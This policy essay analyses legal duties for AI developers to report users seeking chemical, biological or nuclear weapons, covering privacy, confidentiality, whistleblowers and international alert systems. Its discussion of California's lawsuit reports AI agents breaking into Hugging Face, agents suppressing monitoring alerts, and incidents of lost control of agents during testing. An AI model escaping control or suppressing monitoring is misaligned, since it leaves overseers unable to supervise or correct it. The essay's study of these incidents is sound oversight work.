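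The decline is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a narrow reporting law. Snowden revealed secret mass government surveillance programs, and the story dominated the news for months. A published rule covering a few dozen agents might frighten far fewer people, or it might frighten more, because chatbot users type their questions into a personal account. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so surveillance may not explain the whole decline.

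Surveys show that people worry about AI and their privacy, but not whether this changes their behavior. According to Osman, 83 percent of Canadians polled in 2025 had this worry. In a separate survey, 62 percent thought the government respected their privacy rights, while 40 percent thought businesses did. Canadians may therefore object less to a public authority seeing a flagged chat than privacy advocates expect, although neither survey included a question about that.

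AI companies could measure how a reporting duty affects what users ask. If one country adopted such a duty and a similar country didn't, a company could use aggregate counts to compare how often users in each asked about toxins, infections or medication before and after the change. Lawmakers could require companies to publish those counts.

### Misuse by the authorities

Governments could use reports collected to prevent mass murder for other purposes. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find another reason to need it. The history of intelligence databases supports her concern. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times, including for information about racial-justice protesters and people suspected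 of taking part in the January 6 riot.

A reporting law could limit this by allowing officials to use the reports only to prevent or prosecute CBRN attacks, and by requiring them to record every search. But the FBI also had rules, and broke them. Collecting less data would be a more reliable protection, because officials can't misuse conversations they never receive. A few hundred reviewed weapons reports would therefore be much less dangerous than an archive of everything a classifier had flagged.

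### Geist's case for transparency

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that governments should make companies explain their reporting decisions instead of making them report more users. He would require companies to disclose how they decide when to escalate a case and to publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If the companies' standards for escalation proved too strict, he suggests, the government could help develop uniform ones that better balance safety and privacy.

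Geist objects to lower reporting thresholds mainly because they would be hard to confine to chatbots. Technology companies also handle text messages, emails and stored documents, so the same rule would presumably apply to nearly everything people write. Geist also compares a chat to a private message, since nobody else can see it. A 2021 Canadian proposal for proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police, Geist notes, drew widespread criticism.

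If OpenAI had published its reporting threshold in 2025, officials and outside experts could have objected to the requirement for a target, means and timing before the company decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Publication would also make it harder for a company to change its criteria quietly. Geist's plan would expose no additional conversations to the police, which is its main advantage over a reporting duty.

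Transparency doesn't ensure that the police learn about a particular person, though. A company could publish a reporting threshold that is far too high, follow it and report nobody. Geist would judge OpenAI both by its processes and by whether it followed them, but public criticism of a bad process wouldn't force a company to change it. The proposal for uniform standards partly addresses this problem. Standards that companies had to follow would amount to a reporting duty, but one based on better evidence.

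The worry that reporting could extend to all written expression is also weaker for CBRN weapons than for violence in general. A law could cover only listed agents and only conversations that an employee had already read. Such a law would affect very few users and give email providers no reason to start reading mail. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who supports regulating chatbots, similarly told Osman that the government would have to define the threshold for sharing chats very narrowly. Parliament could still widen the list later, so this doesn't fully answer Geist's objection, but each addition would need a public decision.

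### Which safeguards would help?

A law could keep the user's name out of the first report. The company would send the relevant passages to a specialist body under a code number, and the body would ask a judge for the name if the conversation seemed dangerous. This would protect most innocent users, because nobody outside the company would learn who they were. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian opposition MP, has proposed that a judge rather than a government body decide when to give access to personal information.

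For disclosing a name alone, "reasonable grounds to suspect" would be a better standard for the judge to apply than probable cause. Gorsuch was confident that investigators would easily get warrants in cases like *Ackerman*, as Courthouse News reported, but those cases involve images that are illegal to possess. Asking how a toxin works is usually legal, so early in a plot there may be no probable cause to believe that anyone has committed a crime. If judges required it, they would refuse to release the names of many of the people the system is meant to find. Canada's Bill C-22 would adopt "reasonable grounds to suspect" for subscriber information, according to a separate report by Hannaford. He opposes the change and wants access limited to serious, imminent and credible threats. A company that found an imminent attack should still give the police the name immediately, and a judge should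 review the disclosure afterward.

Code numbers have two drawbacks. People mention their employers, towns and relatives in chats, so the company would have to remove those details as well. The specialist body also couldn't tell that two companies had reported the same person, unless both turned an email address or phone number into a matching code using a shared secret key. (Without a secret key, anyone could work out the phone numbers by trying them all.)

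Deletion deadlines would reduce the risk of reported data being misused. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain couldn't indefinitely keep the DNA and fingerprints of people it had not convicted. A permanent file on someone who once asked about ricin would raise a similar problem. But someone planning an attack slowly might prompt two weak reports more than a year apart, and if the authority had deleted the first, the second would look like an isolated question. American child-protection law requires companies to preserve reported material for one year, according to PolicyRisk. For weapons, a reasonable compromise would be to delete reports automatically after two years unless an investigation was still open.

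Telling users that they have been reported could make an attack harder to prevent. US law forbids banks that have reported a customer from telling that customer, because a guilty one might destroy evidence or flee. A banned chatbot user already knows that the company noticed something, but not that the police know about it. The authority could wait until it had closed the case to notify the user, and would need a judge's approval to wait longer. Innocent users would then learn that they had been reported, and the authority would have to disclose how often it was wrong.

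Users can't appeal a report they don't know about. OpenAI lets banned users contest the ban, but restoring an account wouldn't remove a report from a police database. A reporting law should therefore require a company that corrects a report to send the correction to everyone who received the original, and require those recipients to delete or amend their copies. Appeals would help with lasting consequences, such as a refused security clearance, but would come too late for someone whose home the police had already searched.

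Verified accounts would let scientists ask technical questions without setting off a report each time. But researchers would give up some privacy, since the company would have to know their names, employers and fields of work. A university virologist could probably get verified in a day, while a retired chemist, an independent journalist or a student in a country without well-known institutions might not be able to get verified at all. The law should therefore not treat the lack of a verified account as grounds for suspicion.

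## Can reports be kept confidential without becoming useless?

A report about a dangerous user also discloses sensitive information about the company that files it. If a model has explained how to make a toxin, the report shows that a safeguard failed. It may also reveal how the company's classifiers work or what an unreleased model can do. Rivals could use some of this information, and a victim's lawyer could use more of it. If the report includes the model's answer, someone else could use it to make the toxin.

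Protecting trade secrets is the weakest reason for a company to stay silent. An AI developer's most valuable secrets are its weights and training methods, and a report about a conversation doesn't have to include either. Details of a classifier are more sensitive, mainly because they would help people evade it. Companies have more reason to worry about lawsuits, investigations and the resulting bad publicity.

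### How real is the legal risk?

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its share sale to investors. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, so an internal record of failed safeguards could become evidence against a company that had advertised those safeguards as effective.

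Three weeks later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

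California's suit against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

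Neither case concerns weapons misuse, and no court has yet tested California's claims. But a company's lawyers will notice that part of the complaint came from disclosures, and they will compare the penalties. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The maximum fine for hiding a reportable incident under the state's AI law is $1 million, which equals the penalty for only 400 such violations. A company could reasonably conclude that reporting an incident might cost it more than hiding it.

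Keeping incidents confidential also carries legal risk, since the alleged deception includes the gap between the 80 incidents recorded and the 27 disclosed. A company could close such a gap by disclosing more incidents or by recording fewer.

### What do the confidentiality clauses protect?

The existing laws mainly protect reports from public disclosure. Only H.R. 9477, the federal incident-reporting bill, would also stop officials from using a report against the company that filed it.

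| Law or bill | Protection from public disclosure | Who else may receive an incident report | Bar on use against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Commission and national authorities | None |
| California | Exempt from public-records requests | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | None |
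| New York | Exempt, including copies the state forwards | Other government bodies | None |
| Illinois | Exempt | Same as California | None |
| H.R. 9477 | Exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws | Federal agencies; the Secretary also informs ten congressional leaders and committee chairs | Yes, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act | Access on a need-to-know basis, but no specific public-records exemption | Attorneys general of states that opt in | None |

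Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows officials to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. Recital 167 explains that confidentiality is meant to help EU and national authorities cooperate. Article 78 also leaves officials free to issue warnings, so they can't cite a company's trade secrets as a reason not to disclose a danger.

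Gauci (2025), a Maltese lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that companies can exploit the article because the act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a company can claim secrecy with little proof. A regulator may therefore have to dispute a secrecy claim before it can read a document. Gauci contrasts this with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain its method. The EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or a court, not the company, decides whether the law protects the information.

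This criticism is less convincing for a first incident report. Article 78 binds officials and doesn't excuse a company from its duty to report under Article 55. The limit matters more when the AI Office asks follow-up questions, for example about the classifier that should have blocked an answer. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which regulators would automatically see the material in a secure setting. That is too long if the material might identify a poisoner. Officials should be able to read it first and settle the secrecy claim afterward.

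*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) exempts reports from public-records law partly because publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. But an attorney general can still sue over what a report reveals. All three acts also preserve existing rights and remedies, so a poisoning victim could sue for negligence and demand the company's records.

The Illinois act exempts employee reports made "under Section 30" from public disclosure, but its whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this drafting error, but an employee deciding whether to contact the state shouldn't have to count on that.

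### Would the bargain in H.R. 9477 work?

Suppose a developer's managers switch off a classifier to save computing power, and as a result its model gives a user a working method for making a toxin. If the developer reported this under the U.S. House bill, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer or obtain it in a lawsuit. The same protection would cover material created solely to prepare the report. Filing the report wouldn't waive trade-secret protection or attorney-client privilege. Federal, state and local governments also couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

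The user gets no such protection, so prosecutors could use the report against a would-be poisoner. The evidence rule also doesn't cover the company's original chat logs, because the company didn't create them solely for the report. A victim's lawyer could still ask for them.

The bill has an exception that would let federal agencies use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety, for example by warning other developers or having the FBI investigate the user. An order to switch the classifier back on would both regulate the company and prevent a risk. The exception seems to allow such an order, because it overrides the ban. But H.R. 9477 itself gives the Secretary of Commerce power to enforce only the reporting duty, so the order would need a basis in another law.

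The exception also applies only to an "agency", which the bill defines as a federal body, while the ban covers state and local governments too. A state attorney general who obtained the report couldn't rely on the exception, even to prevent an attack. The power to share reports has the same limit. Commerce could send one to the FBI, but the bill doesn't expressly let it send one to a city's police.

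Under another exception, a company can still be held liable based on information obtained independently of the report. If an employee told the FTC about the classifier, the agency could sue. It's less clear whether it could sue if it read the report and then subpoenaed the company's emails. The emails already existed, but the agency would have known to look for them only because of the report. A company that expected an investigation might therefore report early, then argue that everything officials found afterward was derived from the report.

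Congress could reduce this problem by adding the word "solely." The 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks has a similar ban on regulatory use, but it applies to information that a government obtained "solely" through the reports. Under that wording, an agency that later found the same facts in the company's emails would have a much stronger case for using them.

Companies would also get the protection in exchange for reports they already had to file. It may still be worth offering, because Commerce's fines for late or missing reports would do more to get reports filed than to make them candid. A developer could comply by describing the toxin conversation accurately while saying as little as possible about why the classifier was off.

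Aviation provides some evidence for the bargain. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, and the program has collected a great many. But it's voluntary, and its protection excludes accidents and crimes. H.R. 9477 has no equivalent exclusion, so a company that knowingly released a dangerous model could get the same protection as one that made an honest mistake.

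A better rule would keep the report and the company's analysis of what went wrong from being used in private lawsuits, but let regulators act on deliberate misconduct and order repairs. Companies would probably be somewhat less candid than under H.R. 9477, but an official who learned that managers had switched off a weapons safeguard to save money could respond.

### The incentive not to look

Not knowing about an incident protects a company more reliably than confidentiality does. H.R. 9477 applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, but it sets no minimum level of testing or monitoring. A developer that wanted fewer reports could skip testing its model's knowledge of toxins, make its classifier less sensitive or delete conversations sooner. It could also have its lawyers run internal investigations, hoping that privilege would cover the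 findings.

Companies also have some reasons to keep looking for problems. California accuses OpenAI of failing to monitor its experiments adequately, so a company can get into trouble for not looking. To sell their models, companies need to know what the models can do. Few would stop testing altogether, but many could find reasons to drop an optional test that had little commercial value and might produce an awkward result.

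Lawmakers can address this most easily for capability reports, by setting a minimum standard for tests. A law could require developers to test each new model for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge before using it widely inside the company, and to repeat the tests after major changes. These tests don't involve real users' conversations, so they avoid the privacy problems of a duty to search chats.

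Arnold and Llerena support minimum requirements and also favor periodic reporting, which gives companies less reason to rush an assessment before a release. Regular filings would also require a developer that had found no incidents to sign a statement saying so, which would at least give officials something to check.

A minimum duty to monitor conversations for users' misuse attempts could raise Fourth Amendment problems in the United States. If lawmakers required effective safeguards instead, an auditor could test them by sending the model prepared suspicious requests and counting how many the company's systems flagged. This would measure what the company misses, which incident reports can't do.

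The Illinois audits, which check only procedures, won't go that far. Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary, though the developer can forbid copying or note-taking and require them to work on its premises. The developer's published framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the developer decides how demanding that process is. Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted version of the audit report.

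The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, another U.S. House of Representatives bill, would do more by judging whether a developer's risk monitoring was adequate and reporting at least every six months. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident, and could see the verifier's unredacted report on request. The developer would choose and pay the verifier, which could make the verifier reluctant to criticize it, but Commerce could revoke the license of a verifier that wasn't independent. Smaller developers wouldn't need a verifier, even if their models were just as good at explaining toxins.

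### Can employees fill the gap?

An employee can reveal an incident that management has decided not to report. California bans retaliation against safety staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

Under California's law, once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can award attorney's fees and quickly order a temporary halt to the retaliation. When deciding whether to order a halt, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up.

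Illinois adds the state emergency agency to the list of permitted recipients. According to METR, Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosures of violations without specifying who may receive them, so disclosures to the press might be protected. Employees whose contracts come under EU law have enforceable protection from retaliation.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that New York's final act has no whistleblower protections. Negotiators removed them along with third-party audits. H.R. 9477 also lacks whistleblower protections. This is a particular weakness because the bill would prevent officials from using a company's report against it, and an employee may be the only independent source of the same facts.

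Even California's rules leave gaps for employees who report weapons attempts. They protect warnings that the company is creating a catastrophic risk or has broken the state's AI law. Suppose a reviewer believes that a user is planning to poison three relatives, but managers refuse to tell the police. Three deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk, and the company has probably broken no reporting rule. The state's general whistleblower law might not help either, because it also mainly protects reports of legal violations. A reporting law should therefore protect anyone who in good faith alerts the authorities to a credible threat to life.

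Employees also can't disclose what nobody at the company has seen. They are a good check on managers who hide a flagged conversation, but only testing or an audit would reveal a conversation that the classifier missed.

### When a report stays in a drawer

Too much secrecy can make even an honest report useless. Arnold and Llerena warn that information will be far less valuable if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois." A company does most of the work of reporting when it investigates an incident and writes it up, but the public gets almost no benefit if the report then stays in an office with little authority or expertise.

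They object in particular to state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to forward incident reports, but don't expressly allow them to forward these assessments. The New York State Senate version lets officials forward both. An internal assessment might be the only record of an alarming test result. If a developer told California that an unreleased model could help novices make a biological weapon, the state's disaster agency might hesitate to pass the warning to federal biologists.

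Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to inform vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They point out that open discussion among outside experts helped everyone understand the Hugging Face breach. Open discussion works less well for weapons misuse. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a toxin by disguising the request in a particular way, other developers urgently need to know, but publishing the technique before they have fixed their own models would also reveal it to people who want to poison others.

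More recipients also mean more chances for a leak. A full account of a failed safeguard could contain both the weapon instructions and a reliable way to get them. Reports under the EU's Code are supposed to include the model's inputs and outputs, which makes them more useful than California's short statement but also more dangerous to store. Officials don't all need the same material. A toxicologist has to read a usable answer from the model, but a legislator deciding whether to change the law just needs to know how often models give such answers.

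### A report in two parts

The FRONTIER Act would let its verifiers put sensitive material in a confidential annex and leave it out of the public report, which would have to describe what was missing and why. Lawmakers could apply the same idea to weapons-misuse reports by having each company file a restricted technical annex and having the authority publish statistics from all of them.

| Information | Restricted annex | Public summary |
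|---|---|---|
| Weapon | The agent and the step the user asked about | A broad class, such as chemical or biological |
| Conversation | Relevant passages, including the model's replies | None |
| Result | A specialist's view of whether the answer would work | Number refused, partly answered and fully answered |
| Safeguard | How the user got around it | Whether it failed and whether the company has fixed it |
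| User | A code number, with the name held separately | Number of users and police referrals |
| Timing | Dates of the conversation, discovery and report | Typical delay before discovery |

The annex shouldn't be sent by ordinary email or stored in a general case-management system. If a conversation contains the most dangerous biological information, the company could keep the full text in a secure room and let cleared officials read it there. Gauci recommends similar facilities for inspecting proprietary algorithms. The authority would still need its own copy if it suspected the company might destroy or alter the record.

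Access also has to be fast. If people have fallen ill, doctors may need to know within minutes which toxin the user asked about, but they don't need to know how to make it. The authority should have someone on duty at all hours who can release the toxin's name without waiting for a committee.

The public summary could identify a company without naming it, because there are so few frontier developers. If it listed one biological case in March involving an unreleased model, journalists might quickly work out which company was responsible. Combining a year's cases and publishing small numbers in ranges would help. But a range of 0 to 249, like the one OpenAI uses for national security requests, would hide nearly everything worth knowing about CBRN cases. Ranges such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 20 would reveal much more, and zero should always be reported as zero.

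Some companies would still be identifiable, but the authority shouldn't hide a serious failure just to spare a company embarrassment. Delaying publication by a few months would give developers time to fix a flaw before it became public. An independent reviewer could check the published figures against the annexes to discourage officials from leaving out awkward information.

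## How could states be obliged to share reports with one another?

A CBRN plotter can easily live in one country, use an AI model whose developer is headquartered in a second, and target people in a third. The laws and bills described so far mostly require reports to authorities in only one of these countries. The UN Security Council could bind all three, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it impose duties on every member state. It used that power in Resolution 1540, but under it states report only on their laws and controls, and don't have to report a person who is trying to build a weapon.

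### What do states report under Resolution 1540?

Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), no state may help a non-state actor obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must also outlaw making, acquiring or using them, and must control the materials, equipment and technology that could go into them. The laws have to cover attempts and accomplices, so someone who tries to make a nerve agent at home should be committing a crime in any country that has complied. (The resolution leaves out radiological weapons, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material.)

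The wording on reports is softer. The Council "calls upon" states to describe, within six months, the steps they have taken or intend to take to carry out the resolution. In Council resolutions, this phrase is usually only a request, whereas "decides" creates a duty. A government could respond fully by listing its export laws, without mentioning a plot its police had recently uncovered.

Paragraph 3 might be read to include a duty to warn. It obliges states to combat illicit trafficking in related materials, "including through international cooperation when necessary," and related materials include technology on a national control list. If a chatbot gave someone abroad technical instructions that the chatbot's home state controls, the answer might count as trafficking, and warning the user's government might count as necessary cooperation. This reading is a stretch, and it wouldn't cover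 users whose requests were refused, because a model that refuses hasn't transferred any technology.

States send their reports to the 1540 Committee, which consists of the Council's 15 members. Its *Guidelines for Reporting* leave the format and contents to each state. Experts sort the information into a table called a matrix and mark an X wherever a state has taken a relevant step. The state can comment on its matrix, and the committee publishes it only with the state's consent. According to the committee's *1540 Matrices*, the tables are "not a tool for measuring compliance," and an X doesn't mean a state has fully met an obligation.

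Nearly all states have now reported on these terms, but it took two decades. The Council meeting record *S/PV.5097* shows that only 86 states had reported by December 5, 2004, more than five weeks after the deadline. By April 2006 the 1540 Committee had reports from 129. In October 2025 the total was 185, with eight states still missing, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). Few states send regular updates. The 1540 Committee has counted 539 first and additional reports, about three for each state that has reported, and only two states sent additional information in the year of that count. The reports are a substantial record of national laws, but states update them too rarely to pass on a warning about a poisoner, which has to arrive within hours.

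The committee would also be a poor place to send urgent alerts. In March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Any committee member can block the experts' proposals by objecting. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight and has complained that one member's opposition kept the experts away from regional meetings.

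The committee's list of national contact points would be more useful to a warning system. By March 2026, 157 states had named one, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But a contact point for questions about export laws isn't necessarily staffed at night.

### How do states warn one another about other dangers?

States already have several ways to warn one another about terrorism, disease and radioactive material. The table compares four of them.

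| Channel | Trigger | Speed | Recipient | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001) | Information that could help prevent a terrorist act | No deadline | Other states, with no named office | Binding, but outsiders can't measure it |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern | 24 hours after the state assesses it | World Health Organization (WHO) | Binding, with no penalty |
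| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | An actual or likely radioactive release that could cross a border and endanger another state | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Binding on parties, with no penalty |
| IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database | Loss, theft, trafficking or other unauthorized acts involving radioactive material, including failed attempts | No binding deadline | IAEA, which informs participating states | Voluntary |

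States already have a binding duty to warn one another about terrorism. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001), adopted after the September 11 attacks, obliges every state to take the necessary steps to prevent terrorist acts, "including by provision of early warning to other States by exchange of information." Suppose an AI company told the FBI that a user in Canada was planning to release a nerve agent in a crowd for a political cause. The United States would arguably already have to warn Canada under this resolution.

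The duty is vague, however, because Resolution 1373 doesn't define terrorism or set the level of suspicion at which a state must act. A man who wants to poison relatives for their money is probably not a terrorist under any country's law. The resolution also doesn't require companies to report to their governments, so a developer that bans a user and says nothing leaves its government with no warning to pass on.

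Outsiders can't tell how well states comply. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments* explains that national reports after 2006 aren't public, that global surveys ended in 2021, and that the committee's detailed assessment of a state goes only to that state. The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025) adds that reports on country visits sometimes appear long after the visit, if at all, and that it is unclear how far states act on them. Even if all these documents were public, they wouldn't show whether a particular warning had arrived in time, because they mainly assess laws and capacities.

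The health regulations have a much clearer trigger. A state must notify the WHO if officials judge that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. States must also share what they know about an unusual event whatever its origin, which would cover the deliberate release of a pathogen but probably not a conversation about releasing one.

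The WHO can ask a government about a suspected outbreak that the government hasn't reported. At the end of 2019 it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a local health authority's website and an online disease-alert service. It asked China for information on January 1, 2020, and received it on January 3, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. The United States, where many frontier developers have their headquarters, withdrew from the WHO in January 2026, so the organization would be an awkward hub for AI reports.

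Governments wrote the nuclear convention within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union admitted only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires contact points that are reachable at all times, and it applies even when a release is only likely. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no state reported an accident.

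In both systems, outsiders can sometimes catch a government that stays silent, because fallout and sick people cross borders. A conversation with a chatbot leaves no such trace, so no foreign laboratory will detect an incident if the developer and its government both keep quiet. A duty to share AI reports would therefore need another check, such as published statistics and protection for employees who come forward.

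The IAEA database comes closest to covering attempts, because it includes thefts and sales that failed or that police stopped. More than 140 states take part and have reported over 4,000 incidents since 1993, most with no known link to trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA sends details to participating governments and publishes totals. Governments report these embarrassing events voluntarily, and the system doesn't punish them for it. But nobody knows how many they have left out, and some reports arrive long after the event.

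### What exists for AI?

The EU's AI Office could receive a report about an attack in Canada. Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement with those countries protects it adequately. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this article because the AI Office will receive information that bears on American public safety. They also want closer sharing with the UK's AI Security Institute. They concede that setting up such a system would cost something at first, but say it would add little regulation.

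Article 78(5) permits sharing but doesn't require it, so the AI Office wouldn't have to warn Canada. The article also mentions regulators, not police, which suits information about a failed safeguard better than a warning about a person. France or Germany might have a separate duty under Resolution 1373 if its own officials saw the report and the attack was terrorism.

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 that lists 29 items of information about an AI incident and treats seven as mandatory. Governments can build the list into their own rules but don't have to. Shared fields would let a French official read an American report without first learning what counts as a critical safety incident in California, but they wouldn't oblige the United States to send the report.

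The OECD also runs an online monitor of AI incidents, but it is not a system of state reports. *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, its entry on the ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons, is an AI-generated text based on news articles. The entry classifies the case as an incident because the answers could enable serious harm, although there is no known victim. Under the EU's definition, the same case wouldn't be a serious incident. Two governments using the same form but different definitions could therefore disagree about whether they had anything to report.

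On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, committing to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems." The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories recognize the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm," whether between companies and governments, among governments or among companies.

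The declaration's wording is broad enough to cover attempts, since a determined effort to make a nerve agent is surely a precursor signal of serious harm. But the drafters named CBRN weapons only in an earlier passage on evaluating models. On sharing reports, the signatories commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help." The text sets no reporting deadline or threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak, and CeSIA is right at least about shared alerts.

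The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists, while the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. The United States, China, Google, Meta and DeepSeek are on neither. An American official with a report about a Canadian user therefore works for a government that made no commitment in Paris, although OpenAI and Anthropic could alert Canada themselves.

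At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more transparency about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. The summit's declaration urged investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

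Guterres repeated the call at the Security Council the next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He suggested working through two UN initiatives, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel. As of December 5, there is no sign that any government has put forward a draft, which isn't surprising after 12 days. The year would end in November 2027, shortly before the 1540 Committee's deadline for a comprehensive review of how states have carried out its resolution. That review would be a natural time to propose a reporting duty for AI.

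### An illustrative clause

No state has proposed the following text. It shows how short a Security Council clause could be.

*Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council decides that:*

1. Each state where a frontier developer has its headquarters shall require the developer to report a user to a national authority within 24 hours, once a trained employee has read the conversation and found reasonable grounds to suspect that the user is trying to make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon, whether or not the model answered.
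2. Each state shall name a contact point that can send and receive alerts at any hour.
3. If the user also appears to have obtained a workable method, looked for materials or chosen a target, the authority shall send an urgent alert within six hours to the states where the user and any known target appear to be. It shall send any other report that it still considers well founded to the user's state within seven days.
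4. After a suspected CBRN attack, the affected state may send a suspect's name, email address or telephone number to the contact points of the states described in paragraph 1. Those states shall have their developers check for matching accounts and shall reply within 24 hours with anything that bears on a continuing danger.
5. Each state shall publish every year how many users its developers reported, how many alerts it sent and received, and how many proved to be false alarms.
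6. States shall use alerts only to prevent, investigate or prosecute CBRN attacks. A state may conceal how it obtained information but shall not withhold the warning itself. It shall not identify a person to a state where that person would face a real risk of torture or political persecution.
7. These duties shall expire after five years unless the Council renews them.

Paragraph 1 uses the suspicion threshold that best suits a short list of very dangerous agents, and it requires reports but not searches. Most of its burden would fall on the few states with frontier developers. To avoid sending the contact points too many alerts, an urgent alert would also require one of the signs in paragraph 3.

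The six-hour limit is a judgment. The 24 hours allowed by the health regulations seem too long if someone may already have a toxin, while one hour would leave no time to check whether the user works for a laboratory. A state that learns of an attack planned for that night should call at once.

Alerts would go directly from state to state, as the nuclear convention allows, so no member of the 1540 Committee could delay them by objecting. The committee could collect the yearly statistics. Paragraph 5 would also let outsiders compare the figures that states report. If American authorities said they had sent 40 alerts to Canada and Canada said it had received 12, the difference would need an explanation.

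### Three test cases across three countries

Suppose that the developer is in the United States, the user is in Canada and the target is in France.

**The refused user** has asked repeatedly for help with a nerve agent. An employee reads the conversation, finds no sign of research or safety testing, and the company reports the user to the American authority within 24 hours. He has no workable method. If he also hasn't looked for materials or chosen a target, no urgent alert is required, and the authority has up to seven days to make its own checks before telling Canada. It doesn't tell France, because nothing identifies France as a target. If he had mentioned a concert hall in Paris, the authority would have to alert both Canada and France within six hours.

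The authority would have to guess where the user lives. A user in Ottawa who hides their location with a foreign internet connection might appear to be in Norway, and the warning would then go to Norwegian police. They could return it or pass it on, but the mistake would cause a delay.

**The late discovery** is urgent from the start, because a usable answer counts as a workable method. Under the clause, the time limits run from when an employee has read the conversation, even though the answer is weeks old. The company has 24 hours and the authority has six, so Canada would receive the alert at most 30 hours after that reading. Canadian police could then check whether the user had bought any ingredients. The alert should include the model's replies.

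In **the attack** case, three people die in France, and French police identify a Canadian suspect. The developer doesn't know that its user was the killer, so paragraphs 1 and 3 have no effect. Paragraph 4 would let France send the suspect's email address and telephone number to the American contact point and receive a reply within a day. The reply might identify the toxin or an accomplice.

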